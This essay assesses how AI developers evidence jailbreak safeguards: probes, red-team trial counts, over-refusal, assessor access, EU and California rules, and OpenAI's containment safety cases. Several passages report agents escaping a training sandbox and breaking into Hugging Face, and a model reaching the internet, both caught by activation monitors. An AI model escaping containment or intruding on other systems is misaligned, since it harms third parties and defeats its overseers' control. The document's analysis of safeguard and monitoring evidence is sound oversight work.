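The compute required is a serious obstacle to using certificates, since erase-and-check can need more than a billion checks to cover six scattered tokens. It is a poor explanation for not using probes, since Anthropic's latest system with a probe adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. OpenAI monitors its own agents with a system that reads the model's activations at every token and sends anything suspicious to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the compute it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold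 over cyber risks* (2026). Although OpenAI built the system to catch misbehaving models rather than people misusing them, it shows that a company will accept a large increase in compute when it is worried enough.

Over-refusal limits how strict a safeguard can be, not how well it is tested. In practice, though, developers use over-refusal to make up for weak evidence. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the company tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked on false alarms. A developer that knew more precisely where its classifiers fail could block fewer borderline requests, so over-refusal ought to be a commercial reason to pay for better assurance.

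The science is still immature for certificates and for explanations of how a model refuses. Seth and Sankarapu think that assessors could already check probes in sealed environments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they describe the full set of experiments on models above 405 billion as aspirational. Assessors can use red-teaming, positive controls and confidence limits before that science matures.

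### Access and secrecy

Anyone can attack a hosted model by sending it text, and outsiders sometimes supply evidence that a developer hasn't, as FAR.AI did for xAI's Grok 4.5. But a proper positive control requires a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. Outside teams also depend on the developer for protection from account bans and for the logs needed to study real misuse.

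Access is growing fastest for research on models that misbehave unprompted, rather than for research on misuse. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements to study this problem with four independent assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and the other three will study alignment, monitoring and training.

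Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions.

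Similar terms would suit misuse, where some secrecy is justified because a full account of a jailbreak shows readers how to use it. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a study locating the parts of a model responsible for refusals could help someone disable them. But reporting that 12 people spent 600 hours and found two universal jailbreaks gives an attacker almost nothing, so the need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold methods but not counts.

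Outsiders learn of some failures only if the developer reports them. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. A red team could have tested the classifiers perfectly on the public product without learning of the gap. Checking that a safeguard is on everywhere requires a list of every way to access the model, which is tedious to compile but needs no new science.

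### Release pressure and weak incentives

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The shortest gap between releases was three weeks, and a trial that compares novices with and without a model, or a long red-team exercise repeated by fresh teams, could easily take longer. Comparing each model's safeguards with the previous model's is a natural response to this schedule.

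Companies do sometimes delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, he said it would not yield to commercial pressure. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) replies that the company has yet to show how the commitment changes its products. Anthropic also used the delay mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The delay is therefore good evidence that release dates can move, but only weak evidence that companies will move them to test misuse safeguards better.

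Seth and Sankarapu mainly blame incentives. They describe three pressures that favour quick tests of outputs: the race to release, competition between countries, and the fact that such tests are easier to run. Once regulators accept these tests as evidence, later rules tend to copy the standard. Seth and Sankarapu offer this as a reason to expect the gap to last, not as a proven mechanism.

The Fable 5.2 announcement fits their account. Customers notice blocked requests, so Anthropic had a reason to measure how far these fell in each field. Hardly any customer can tell whether the safeguards take 40 hours or 400 to defeat. Publishing that figure would give critics a number to attack, which a competitor could avoid by writing only "robust". This is an inference from what companies publish, since outsiders don't know why they leave a figure out.

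Incentives can change quickly when a failure has serious consequences for the developer. Anthropic had a new classifier within weeks of the government's action against Fable 5. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems and expanded its monitoring. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control". These pressures lead OpenAI to put more of its effort into containing its own models.

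### What the rules require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, a voluntary way to show compliance, goes beyond this by calling for safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies could both comply while providing very different evidence.

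California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Developers publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risks and must report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu note that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required a third party to check safety. They also write, incorrectly, that SB 53 has no civil penalties. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, though this is small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. OpenAI uses a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address both the Californian and the European rules.

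Neither approach does much to show readers how many people attacked a safeguard and how many succeeded, but rules for auditors might. In September 2026 OpenAI announced its support for several California bills, including SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. A standard that required auditors to ask for trial counts and a positive control would make it harder for companies to benefit from leaving them out. If auditors only had to confirm that testing had taken place, the standard would add their confirmation but no new evidence.

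Beyond audits, Amodei has proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and regulators with the power to block a release. Such a regulator would have to specify how much evidence is enough, which neither the EU's Code nor SB 53 does.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, mostly for containment. In September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model must now pass a safety review before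 it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes (isolated computing environments), which teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of. Here the suspected attacker is the model, and the company controls nearly everything around it. Engineers can disconnect the training computers from the internet and test whether the isolation works. With misuse, the attacker is a customer, and the company can't cut a chatbot off from its customers. A safety case for containment also doesn't require estimating how many strangers will attempt an attack or how long they will persist, which are the least certain numbers in Clymer and colleagues' example.

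Some of the evidence would carry over. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded the system because of that attack, so a good result was likely. A separate incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a faulty setting, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. For every new jailbreak, a developer could record how long the system took to flag it and how long a person then took to begin a review.

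The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to hold back a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks of misuse. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and senior management can accept or reject its advice.
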